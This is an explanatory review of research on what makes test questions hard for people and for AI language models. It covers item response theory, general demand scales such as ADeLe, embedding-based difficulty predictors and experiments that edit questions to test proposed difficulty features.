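The state test that Schneider and colleagues studied gives similar evidence on a much larger scale. Experts had matched each item to one of three achievement levels. For questions on literary texts in grade 3, for example, the lowest level involves identifying a basic element such as a character or the setting, and the highest involves analyzing such elements using evidence from across the passage. Each step up in level added 0.74 to an item's difficulty in a regression that also included grade. Going from the lowest level to the highest therefore added about 1.5, compared with 0.8 for going from grade 3 to grade 8.

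The experts had also rated each item's Depth of Knowledge, a common scale for the complexity of thinking a question requires, but it added only 0.12 per level. Perhaps a general rating of the question misses what makes it hard on a particular passage. The achievement levels may have had an unfair advantage, however. Teachers and item writers wrote the level descriptions after the state had set the cut scores between levels, using 80 items per grade. If they could see which items fell above and below those scores, and if the same items were among the 1,493, the levels partly reflect the difficulties they are supposed to predict.

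The format of the answer mattered too. Items that let students select several options were about 0.6 units harder than multiple-choice items in the same test, and items that required them to select or drag pieces of text were about 0.9 units harder. In NAEP, the share of fully correct answers was about 16 points lower when students had to write their own. But those questions also required more pieces of information and more abstract thinking, so the format doesn't explain the whole difference.

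### The same passage for different readers

How hard an item is depends on what the reader already knows, as well as on the passage and question. Rahman and Mislevy (2017), in *Integrating Cognitive Views Into Psychometric Models for Reading Comprehension Assessment*, added each reader's interest in and knowledge of a passage's topic to an LLTM, and found them significantly related to difficulty. In such a model, an item can be harder for one reader than for another with the same general ability.

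Toyama found small effects of this kind. Shorter sentences and familiar words generally helped readers with large vocabularies more than those with small ones, particularly when readers had to recall specific information without looking back at the passage. Frequent references to time had the opposite effect, helping readers with small vocabularies.

Valencia and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which McNamara and others varied how explicitly a text connected its ideas. Readers who knew little about the topic did better with the more explicit version. Readers who knew a lot gained a deeper understanding from the less explicit one, apparently because they had to work out the connections themselves.

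## Are the items that are hard for people also hard for AI models?

The features in the reading studies predicted difficulty for people. They are useful for AI evaluation only if the same things are hard for AI models. On exam questions, difficulty for people and difficulty for models are only weakly related. A feature that predicts difficulty for people is therefore worth testing on AI models, but its weight in the prediction will probably differ.

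A model's behavior can reflect human difficulty in three ways that are easy to confuse. The model may fail the items that people fail. It may be able to state how hard people find an item, whatever its own results. Or it may be able to imitate a weaker student, making that student's mistakes on request. A model may do one of these without the others, just as a good teacher can know which fraction problems ten-year-olds get wrong and still solve them correctly.

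### Do models fail where people fail?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, studied all three abilities using 21 language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and four exams whose items had known difficulty for people. To see where the language models failed, they fitted a Rasch model to the language models' answers and compared the resulting item difficulties with the human ones.

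| Exam | Items | Correlation of model and human difficulty | Items that at least 90% of models solved | Same share among the third hardest for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 76% | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 36% | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 46% | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 55% | 32% |

Many items were hard for people and easy for nearly every model, but hardly any were easy for people and hard for most models.

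These correlations probably understate the agreement. For three quarters of the medical questions, at least 19 of the 21 models answered correctly, so the Rasch model can give those questions only three different difficulties (for 19, 20 or 21 correct answers). Their correlation would be low even if the models' few failures were all on the questions students find hardest. The medical exam's correlation of 0.13 is therefore better evidence that the exam was too easy for these models than that models and students find different questions hard. The SAT correlation is also limited, because the SAT's human difficulties come in only three categories.

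Other studies also found weak agreement. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between how hard 2,000 mathematics problems were for 35 models and the difficulty levels people had assigned them. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) reports low correlations for earlier models on China's college entrance exam.

A model's confidence contains more information than a right or wrong answer. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared the probability that each of 18 models gave to the correct option with the share of people who chose it, using 1,053 multiple-choice items from NAEP and the Cambridge reading tests. The correlations were highest on the easiest level of the Cambridge items, at 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. On fourth-grade history items, some models were significantly more confident when the item was harder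 for students. Larger models didn't have clearly higher correlations.

*From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (Tang, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) found that people's accuracy on GRE questions fell as the official difficulty level rose, while models' accuracy showed no clear decline. The human result comes from only five students, but the model result doesn't depend on them.

Difficulty for models and students seems to match better across subjects than across individual items. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto gave ten models 358 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam. Mathematics was the hardest of the four subjects for students and for nine of the ten models, and human sciences were easier for both groups. They don't report a correlation between student and model difficulty on individual items,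 so the same mathematics questions may not be the hardest for both groups.

### Can models judge what people find hard?

Li and colleagues also showed the models each question with its correct answer and asked how hard students would find it. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with human difficulty. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, and the more capable GPT-5 reached only 0.34. They conclude that models' own failures match human difficulty less well than their ratings do. That is true of the best raters but not on average, because the correlations for failures in the table above also average 0.28.

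The models' difficulty ratings were nearly unrelated to their own mistakes. A model rated an item it had answered wrongly as harder than one it had answered correctly only about 56% of the time.

In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 ENEM questions from 1 to 10. With the best prompt for each model, the correlations between rated and actual difficulty ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. Every model underestimated difficulty on average, o3 by about 3 points. The models' typical errors were between 1.40 and 2.25 points, whereas rating every question at the average difficulty would have given an error of 1.19. Adding a constant to a model's ratings removes much of the bias but doesn't improve its ranking of the questions.

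The models saw a slightly different exam from the students, because Brant and colleagues translated the questions into English and replaced images with descriptions. Students found mathematics questions with visuals easier than those without, while the models rated both about equally hard. A graph may help a student in a way that a written description of it doesn't.

*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports correlations of −0.14 to 0.14 between models' estimates of how many students would solve NAEP mathematics questions and the questions' actual difficulty for students. Models also tend to rate items as too easy, and newer models have not clearly overcome this. GPT-5.4 did the same in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*.

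### Can models imitate weaker students?

When Li and colleagues told models to answer as weak, average or strong students, accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the medical exam normally and 93.9% as a weak student. Averaging a model's difficulty ratings over these roles helped, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to random errors cancelling out.

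*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) treated 42 models, each given four role-play prompts, as 168 test-takers for the Cambridge reading items. How well an item separated strong from weak test-takers in this group had a correlation of only 0.23 with how well it separated strong from weak students. That correlation came mainly from real differences between the models, not from the roles they played. Using a weak model therefore seems a better way to get a weak test-taker's answers than asking a strong model to pretend.

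*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes somewhat better results for ranking items by difficulty than for estimating the difficulties themselves. In one example it cites, the typical error was 1.90 on items whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. Guessing 0 for every item would have given an error of at most 2. If the simulated students are too similar, the estimated difficulties also bunch together.

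Li et al. and Chen et al. used short instructions to set a student's level. Training a model on real students' mistakes might work better, but Li et al. did not try it.

### Human time and model difficulty

The best evidence that people and models find the same work hard comes from longer tasks, and it measures difficulty for people by how long they take instead of how often they fail. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has estimates of how long skilled people need for 170 computing tasks, which range from single-step operations to hours of software engineering and AI research. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted a 2PL to AI results on these and other tasks, and found that difficulty for the models rose linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty went with a 2.26-fold increase in human time.

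Measuring task length on a logarithmic scale makes sense if a model has the same risk of making a mistake that makes it fail for each minute of human work the task requires. Halving that risk would double the length of the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two.

The R² of 0.81 is high partly because the tasks vary so widely in length, just as text complexity explains more of the difficulty when passages span 12 grades. On Cybench, a separate set of cybersecurity challenges, predicted and actual human times had an R² of 0.45. Liu and colleagues also left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved. But 92% of the predicted times were within a factor of two of the actual times, and the predictions were more accurate than the estimates that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro produced when prompted directly.

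An item's difficulty for people can be measured by how long they take or by how often they fail, and the two measures can disagree. Copying a long table by hand takes hours, but most people can do it, while most people would take only a minute to answer a question about a rare disease and get it wrong. This may be why *BRIDGE* and the exam studies reach such different results. If so, features that add steps to a task should carry over from people to models better than features that demand rare knowledge, which many models already have. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing the weights of both kinds of feature for people and models.

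### When the test-takers are models

AI evaluations have far fewer test-takers than large exams, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) points out. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate item parameters well. It also passes on a useful check, which is to generate artificial answers from the fitted model, fit the model again to those answers, and see whether the second fit recovers the same difficulties.

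Models' errors are also less independent than people's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both answer wrongly, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they share a developer or an architecture, or if both are accurate overall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A single misleading option can therefore make an item hard for many models.

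Suppose 50 models come from five developers, ten from each, and results on an item correlate at 0.5 between models from the same developer after allowing for ability. Each group of ten then provides as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent models, so all 50 are equivalent to about nine. In the earlier example of noisy difficulties, the ceiling on R² was 0.91 with 50 independent models. It falls to about 0.64 with nine.

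Memorization is another problem, because a model that saw an item and its answer in training can get it right regardless of the item's features. For example, a test-taker of ability 0.5 has a 10% chance of correctly answering "How much longer is the museum open on Saturday than on Monday?" If a third of the models had memorized the answer, about 40% would get it right. The question would then look as easy as "For how long is it open on Saturday?", and the estimated weight per fact would be too low.

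Models can share errors without memorization. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people. The correlation was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers might have leaked into training data.

The prompt can even change which items are harder. Tang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on two kinds of SAT mathematics question. With a few examples in the prompt, it got 32% of one kind right and 74% of the other. With a prompt that made it explore several lines of reasoning, it got 76% and 72%. An evaluator should either keep the prompt fixed or treat each combination of model and prompt as a separate test-taker. Scores can also depend on the scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* cites a finding that changing it moved one model's score by up to 30 percentage points.

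### Items that are harder for one group

Differential item functioning means that an item is harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal ability. In Taschetto and Fileto's study, for example, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 each got about 75% of the ENEM questions right, but GPT-4o got 30% in mathematics and 96% in human sciences, while DeepSeek R1 got 68% and 82%. The mathematics questions were much harder for GPT-4o than one would expect from its overall score.

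If a feature is responsible, an explanatory model can include it by giving the feature a different weight for each group. For the museum queries, suppose each fact after the first adds 0.6 to the difficulty for people but only 0.2 for AI models:

difficulty = −0.6 + 0.6 × extra facts + 0.9 × inferred − 0.4 × extra facts × AI

Here AI is 1 for an AI model and 0 for a person. The last part of the formula is the feature-by-model term. The chances below are for test-takers of ability 0.5.

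| Query | Extra facts | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for AI models | Chance for people | Chance for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the museum open on Saturday? | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| For how long is it open on Saturday? | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| How much longer is it open on Saturday than on Monday? | 4 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A single extra weight describes the differences on all three queries. Estimating a separate difference for every item would need far more test-takers and wouldn't explain why the items differ.

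To place people and AI models on one scale, researchers need anchor items, which they assume are equally hard for both groups. In the example, the first query is the anchor. Without an anchor, researchers can't tell whether AI models find every item 1 unit easier or are 1 unit more able. If the anchor is easier for one group, the comparison for every other item is off by that difference.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used this method to compare translations of the same items. They tested just over 100 models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and general knowledge questions in seven. They used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. After allowing for the overall difficulty of each language, 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the knowledge questions were significantly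 harder or easier in translation than in English. The groups in this study were language versions, all taken by the same models. No one appears to have published a similar analysis comparing people with AI models.

### Do feature weights last?

Weights from older or smaller models should not be expected to hold for current ones. A weight measures how much harder a feature makes items for a particular group of test-takers, and developers work on their models' weaknesses. If a new generation handles scattered facts better, the weight per fact should fall, but the weight for a weakness that training hasn't addressed could stay the same.

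No 2026 study seems to have tested this argument directly by giving the same items to old and new models and estimating a feature-by-generation term. The GPT-5.4 result is about the model's judgement of how hard items are for students, so it doesn't show that the features that make GPT-5.4 itself fail have changed.

*BRIDGE* is the best evidence that some relationships last. Its METR results come from 14 models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Its Cybench results include later models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and human completion time still predicted difficulty there, though less well. However, only one of the 14 METR models also has Cybench results, so the comparison between the two sets of tasks relies heavily on models' results on other benchmarks.

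Old tests may be too easy to show how weights have changed. If current models solve every item with up to five facts, the weight per fact could be 0.1 or 0.6 and the results would look much the same. Estimating the weight would require items that these models sometimes fail, perhaps ones with 20 or 50 facts.

An evaluator can still use old weights as a starting guess. In a Bayesian fit, the old weights can set the prior, which should be wide enough for results from current models to outweigh it. Holding out the newest model family would then show whether the weights still work. Discriminations need even more caution, since Dhar and colleagues found them much less stable than difficulties across translations of the same items.

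## Which features predict the difficulty of questions put to language models?

Researchers who study reading took many of their features from theories of how people read and answer questions. There is no agreed theory of how language models do this, so AI researchers have looked for features in other ways. Some rate every question on general scales of ability and knowledge. Others use a language model's numerical representation of the question's text, or have a language model compare hard questions with easy ones and propose reasons for the difference.

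### Rating questions on general scales

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is a collection of test items rated by what each one requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built it from existing benchmarks and described it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). The preprint came out in March 2025, and Nature published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

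In the preprint, each item has a demand level on 18 scales. Eleven describe abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five describe knowledge of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and of everyday life. The other two are atypicality and volume. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, tests or online. Volume is proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. It is a promising feature because Liu and colleagues found in *BRIDGE* that difficulty for AI models rose linearly with the logarithm of human time. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is an answer-side feature that measures the chance that a guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

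Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 (the item requires none of what the scale measures) to 5+ and gives three example items for each level. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. To keep the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues aimed to set the levels so that roughly one person in 10^(level − 1) could solve an item, which is nearly everyone at level 1, one person in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. One question about a 58-year-old man is rated 5 for applied sciences (which include medicine), 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning and 0 for spatial reasoning.

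GPT-4o rated each item on each scale separately, using that scale's rubric, reasoning step by step and giving a whole number from 0 to 5. With 16,108 items and 18 scales, it produced 289,944 ratings. As a check, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 by hand, with three people on each, and discussed any large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. By the usual formula for this index, two ratings that agree at 0.86 typically differ by about one level. An error of that size is acceptable in averages over thousands of items, but it is large when explaining why one particular item is hard.

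The items come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, with at most 500 per task. All are text questions with definite answers, from benchmarks on which models like GPT-4 scored below 75%. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 items and removed about a quarter. They removed most of these because GPT-4o judged the reference answer wrong or the question subjective or ambiguous, or because two language models disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. Filtering makes the data cleaner, but it may also have removed some of the hardest items, since GPT-4o may have rejected correct answers to questions that were too hard for it. A researcher who reviewed 50 of the reference answers that GPT-4o had called wrong agreed in 32% of cases and couldn't tell in 62%.

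### Reading a model's ability from its success curve

Zhou and colleagues measure an AI model's ability on one scale by plotting the share of items it gets right at each level and fitting a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

At each level, the curve for a scale excludes items with a higher level on any other scale, because those other demands would distort it. Suppose the question "How much longer is the museum open on Saturday than on Monday?" has level 2 for attention, level 1 for quantitative reasoning, and no more than 1 for anything else. It counts towards the attention curve at level 2 but not the quantitative curve at level 1, because a model could subtract correctly and still fail by overlooking a lunchtime closure.

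On the natural science scale, this leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 items. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, gets 62% of them right. Its ability is 4.3, the level at which its success curve crosses 50%. If the test repeated its 699 level-5 items 500 times, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at level 5 would be the same. Adding other AI models to the study wouldn't change its ability either, whereas the zero of a Rasch scale depends on who took the test.

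The measurements of different abilities overlap. An item with level 4 for both natural science and logical reasoning counts towards both curves, so a model that reasons badly can appear to lack scientific knowledge. Some scales are also correlated with each other. The scale for learning and abstraction, for example, has correlations above 0.8 with two others.

Abilities above 5 are extrapolations because no item is rated above 5. If a model succeeds on 90% of level-3 items and 75% of level-5 items, the curve through those points crosses 50% at level 7. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models in the preprint, solved 84% of the whole collection. Current models would solve more, and their estimated abilities would depend largely on the assumed shape of the curve. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder items and a second set of rubrics to divide the top level into levels from 5 to 10+.

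Comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands can explain why the model fails. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low. Its surplus on the third scale doesn't help. In this respect, the explanation is more like Embretson's multicomponent models than the LLTM, in which an easy part of an item can make up for a hard one.

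### Predicting success on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, for each of the 15 AI models. Each forest predicted from an item's 19 numbers whether its model would get the item right. They compared this approach with a forest that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text, averaged here over the words of the question. They also trained a small language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, to predict success from the full text. The table shows the AUC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

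| Items to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Trained LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

Each predictor covers a single AI model, so differences in ability between models can't raise these figures. On familiar tasks, 19 ratings were as useful as a language model trained on the full text. Once GPT-4o had produced the ratings, training a forest on them took about 4 seconds, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for LLaMA.

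Holding out a task is a fairly mild test, because other tasks from the same benchmark may remain in the training data. A predictor for physics questions from MMLU-Pro could still learn from that benchmark's engineering questions. Holding out whole benchmarks is a harder test, and predictions based on demand levels were clearly better there. Their probabilities were also more accurate, with predicted and actual success rates differing by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for LLaMA.

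Predictors based on word embeddings did worse than chance on new benchmarks. One possible reason is that leaving an easy benchmark out of training makes the remaining items harder on average, so the predictor underestimates the chance of success on the easy items. Zhou and colleagues suggest a more general reason, which is that embeddings and full text contain details that correlate with success on some benchmarks but not others, whereas a level of logical reasoning should mean the same thing on every benchmark.

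Predictions from the demand levels were also less accurate on new benchmarks, especially for models trained to reason at length. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of items hard enough for the best models. The shortage would be worse for today's models.

GPT-4o, which had rated the items, was the most predictable model on familiar tasks. It was also the most predictable when the predictions came from word embeddings or LLaMA, which didn't use its ratings, so the result may not be due to its ratings reflecting what it finds hard itself.

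Six of the scales predicted about as well as the full set. This simplifies prediction, but if six scales can replace the rest, the data can't show which of several overlapping demands made an item hard. Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal, but the evidence is a correlation between ratings and success.

### Predicting difficulty from an embedding

*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* predicts difficulty without any ratings. It uses the results of 172 language models on 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. Llama 3 8B converts each question and a short description of its dataset into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and the question's difficulty is a weighted sum of those numbers. In effect, this is an LLTM with no residuals and a feature matrix of 4,096 unnamed columns.

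Instead of fitting a Rasch model first and then regressing its difficulties on the embeddings, the study trains the predictor jointly with the Rasch model, by putting the weighted sum into the formula in place of difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − weighted sum of the embedding)))

The software then alternates between averaging over the test-takers' possible abilities, which it assumes follow a bell curve, and adjusting the weights to make the observed answers more probable.

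Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, a question's embedding was (0.2, −1.0), and the current weights were 1.5 and −0.8. The question's predicted difficulty would be 0.2 × 1.5 + (−1.0) × (−0.8) = 1.1, and a language model of ability 0.5 would have a 0.35 chance of answering correctly. If most models of about that ability answered correctly, the software would change the weights to lower the predicted difficulty. This would also lower the predicted difficulty of other questions with similar embeddings.

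Answers to one question can improve the predictions for others, and questions that more models have answered influence the predictions more. Once the software has found the weights, it can predict the difficulty of a new question from the question's embedding alone, without further testing.

The researchers compared these predictions with ordinary calibration, which estimates each question's difficulty from the answers to it. The two methods had similar AUCs across the 22 datasets, on both the fitting data and the held-out data. Embeddings from another language model, Mistral 7B, gave similar results. But these AUCs cover many language models at once, so they partly reflect differences in the models' ability, and they don't show how much of the variance in difficulty the embeddings predict.

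Even a very accurate predictor of this kind wouldn't explain difficulty, and neither do the numbers the Duolingo model takes from BERT. Someone drafting a question can't change a single number in its embedding without changing others. Thirteen of the 22 datasets also have fewer questions than an embedding has numbers, so the answers to any one dataset's questions aren't enough to determine the weights. A predictor trained on all the datasets together could use the dataset descriptions to identify which dataset a question came from and predict a difficulty close to that dataset's average.

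For 67 language models with known training computation, the researchers modelled ability as rising with the logarithm of that computation. This predicted answers in held-out data with an AUC of 0.82. They propose that ability measures how well a language model matches the text it was trained on, and that a question is hard if the training data contained little text like it. The predictor might therefore be picking up how rare similar text was in the training data, but they did not test this. ADeLe's atypicality scale roughly captures the same idea, although it relies on GPT-4o's judgement of what is common rather than on the training data.

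### Letting a language model propose the reasons

Cui and colleagues used a language model to find features that people can read. Besides GSM8K's school mathematics problems, they studied BBH-structured and Winogrande. BBH-structured contains six kinds of reasoning puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard, and Winogrande tests whether the test-taker can use common sense to decide what a blank in a sentence refers to. As with GSM8K, the difficulties come from Rasch models, fitted to the answers of 5,000 language models for Winogrande and 3,811 for BBH-structured.

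They then divided each dataset into three parts. From one part they repeatedly drew hard and easy questions, either 20 of each or five pairs, and gave them to Gemini 3.1 Pro with their reference answers and difficulties. They asked it for short statements that tended to be true of the hard questions and false of the easy ones, or the reverse. Cui and colleagues used the large groups to find broad patterns and the pairs to find narrower ones, and combining the two usually worked better than using either alone. They merged similar statements and then used Gemini 3.7 Flash to label which statements were true of which questions, producing a feature matrix of ones and zeros.

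The researchers used a separate part of each dataset to choose among the statements. They ran the lasso, a form of regression that gives unhelpful features a weight of exactly zero, on 100 random subsets and kept the statements it selected most often. This left 40 statements for GSM8K, 12 for BBH-structured and 44 for Winogrande.

The remaining questions were not used to find or choose the statements. This improves on the reading studies in which researchers developed their scoring rules while looking at the results for the same items.

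The table below lists some of the strongest statements. The gap is the average difficulty of the test questions that fit the statement minus the average difficulty of those that don't.

| Dataset | Statement | Share of questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Later calculations use the results of earlier ones | 51% | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | The solver has to work out a rate, ratio or percentage, not just apply one | 9% | 2.0 |
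| GSM8K | The solver has to set up an equation and solve it | 4% | 1.4 |
| BBH-structured | The solver has to put five or more things in order | 24% | 1.4 |
| BBH-structured | Finding the requested position requires the whole order | 17% | 1.3 |
| BBH-structured | Many of the answer options are plausible | 29% | 0.6 |
| Winogrande | The answer depends on a chain of causes with an unstated step | 26% | 0.9 |
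| Winogrande | The answer depends on unstated knowledge of how objects behave | 21% | 0.7 |

A gap of 1.5 reduces an even chance of success to 18%. These gaps are not weights, so one can't add them up for a question that fits several statements. For example, a problem that requires an equation probably also has calculations that build on earlier ones, which would account for part of its gap of 1.4.

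Several of the statements resemble features that predicted difficulty for people in the reading studies, such as how much information the reader had to combine and how plausible the other possible answers were. This similarity is encouraging, though the kinds of question differed. Other statements may be unrelated to difficulty. For example, the 95% interval for the gap on GSM8K problems that involve adding or converting lengths of time is −0.2 to 2.5, which includes zero.

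### How well the statements predict difficulty

Cui and colleagues used a linear regression on the selected statements to predict the difficulty of the test questions. The table compares the regression's held-out R² with that of several other predictors. RoBERTa is a small language model that they trained to predict difficulty from the question's text. EDISA is an earlier method that groups similar questions and then uses a language model to describe each group.

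| Predictor | GSM8K | BBH-structured | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements from Cui and colleagues | 0.373 | 0.580 | 0.090 |
| Statements from EDISA | 0.368 | 0.485 | −0.014 |
| RoBERTa | 0.362 | 0.646 | −0.038 |
| Embeddings from Qwen3 | 0.200 | 0.533 | 0.000 |
| Embeddings from Gemma 3 | 0.191 | 0.554 | −0.019 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, given ten examples | 0.346 | 0.139 | −0.134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given ten examples | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.080 |

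The lead over EDISA and RoBERTa on GSM8K is so small that it is weak evidence of a real difference. The published percentages of GSM8K questions that fit each statement are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test set of about 200 questions. With that many questions, an R² of 0.37 would have a standard error of about 0.05.

These predictions are also rough. The typical error on GSM8K was 1.44, compared with about 1.82 for guessing the average difficulty every time. If a test-taker's ability equals a question's predicted difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 0.5, but an error of 1.44 would make the true chance either 0.19 or 0.81. Noise in the measured difficulties can't be the main cause of the error, since each measurement is based on thousands of language models.

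The higher scores on BBH-structured may be partly due to its templates. Three of its six kinds of puzzle are logical deductions with three, five and seven objects, so a statement about putting five or more things in order partly separates one kind from another. Cui and colleagues split the questions so that each part covered the full range of difficulty, but they did not hold out whole kinds of puzzle. A predictor could therefore do well just by recognizing the kind of puzzle, and RoBERTa, which had the best score, is well suited to doing so.

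Nearly every predictor failed on Winogrande. Cui and colleagues estimate how much better a predictor could do from human judgments of which of two questions was harder, which matched the measured difficulties in 73.4% of pairs. If the judges' impressions and the difficulties both follow bell curves, the correlation between them is sin(π × (0.734 − 0.5)), or about 0.67, and its square is about 0.45.

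The R² of 0.45 that Cui and colleagues treat as a ceiling measures how well people can guess how hard questions are for language models, so a predictor that used features people overlook could exceed it. The comparison still suggests that people can recognize a good deal of what makes these questions hard, and that the 44 statements capture only a fifth as much of the variance as people's guesses do.

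On GSM8K, combining the statements with RoBERTa predicted difficulty better than using either alone, with an R² of 0.468. So RoBERTa could predict about a tenth of the variance in difficulty from features of the text that none of the statements describe. On BBH-structured, adding the statements raised RoBERTa's R² by only 0.008.

### Editing questions to test the statements

Cui and colleagues tested whether the statements describe causes of difficulty. They sampled 50 test questions, worked out which statements could apply to each, and had a language model edit the questions to make a statement true or false while changing as little else as possible. They then gave the original and edited questions to 17 language models for GSM8K and 16 for BBH-structured.

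| Dataset | Purpose of the edits | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Harder | 45.0% | 29.8% | 100 of 141 |
| GSM8K | Easier | 25.6% | 57.8% | 47 of 51 |
| BBH-structured | Harder | 60.6% | 36.8% | 52 of 67 |
| BBH-structured | Easier | 36.8% | 65.3% | 47 of 55 |

After edits meant to make GSM8K questions harder, 14 of 17 language models did worse, and the three exceptions had answered less than 15% of the original questions correctly. After edits meant to make the questions easier, 16 of the 17 did better, including Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy rose from 43% to 94%.

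Retesting thousands of language models would have cost too much, so Cui and colleagues used only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and measured accuracy instead of difficulty. If the same models answer both versions of a question and the Rasch model holds, lower accuracy always means higher difficulty, so accuracy shows which version is harder. Accuracy is less reliable for comparing the sizes of effects, because a change of 10 percentage points near 0% or 100% represents a larger change in difficulty than one near 50%. Converting the GSM8K averages to log-odds gives a change of about 0.7 units for the hardening edits and 1.4 for the easing edits, so the easing edits had the larger effect even after allowing for their lower starting accuracy.

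The cause of these effects is less clear. One statement is that the solver must keep track of four or more things. The language model made this true of a problem about the total cost of shorts, trousers and shoes by adding three shirts at $15 each, which also made the problem longer and added a calculation. Another edit made the statement false of a problem about four dogs by removing one dog and the distance it had to walk, which also left fewer numbers to add. The number of steps could explain both effects even if the number of things did not affect difficulty.

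Almost any edit might also change accuracy for reasons unrelated to the statement it targets. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so some language models may have memorized its problems, and changing the numbers would then make a problem harder whatever else the edit did. This would exaggerate the effect of hardening edits and hide some of the effect of easing edits. The effect of easing edits could also be exaggerated, because the questions chosen for easing were unusually hard, and some may have been hard because of a confusing sentence or a wrong reference answer that rewriting could fix by accident. Edits that changed the names and numbers without changing whether any statement was true would show how large these effects are.

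Cui and colleagues report that most of the statements also worked individually. But 141 hardening edits divided among as many as 40 statements leave only a few questions for each, so the evidence for the statements as a group is stronger than the evidence for any one of them. The results also don't show what would happen with larger models. The strongest models now solve nearly all problems like those in GSM8K, so adding another kind of clothing to a problem may not make it harder for them.

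### Accuracy, interpretation and transfer

The studies used different questions, language models and measures of success, so their main results can't show which approach predicts best. But two of them compared readable features with unreadable ones on the same questions. Demand levels matched a trained LLaMA on familiar tasks, and the statements matched RoBERTa on GSM8K and beat it on Winogrande, though not on BBH-structured. At least in these datasets, researchers lost little accuracy by using features that people can understand.

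Readable features can still differ in how much they explain. Zhou and colleagues set their demand levels partly by how few people could solve an item, so saying that a question is hard because it requires level-5 reasoning comes close to saying that it is hard because few people can do the reasoning. The scales distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure of reasoning, which is useful for comparing models, but they give question writers little guidance on what to change. The feature "the solver must put five or more things in order" shows them what to change, and other researchers can check it by counting.

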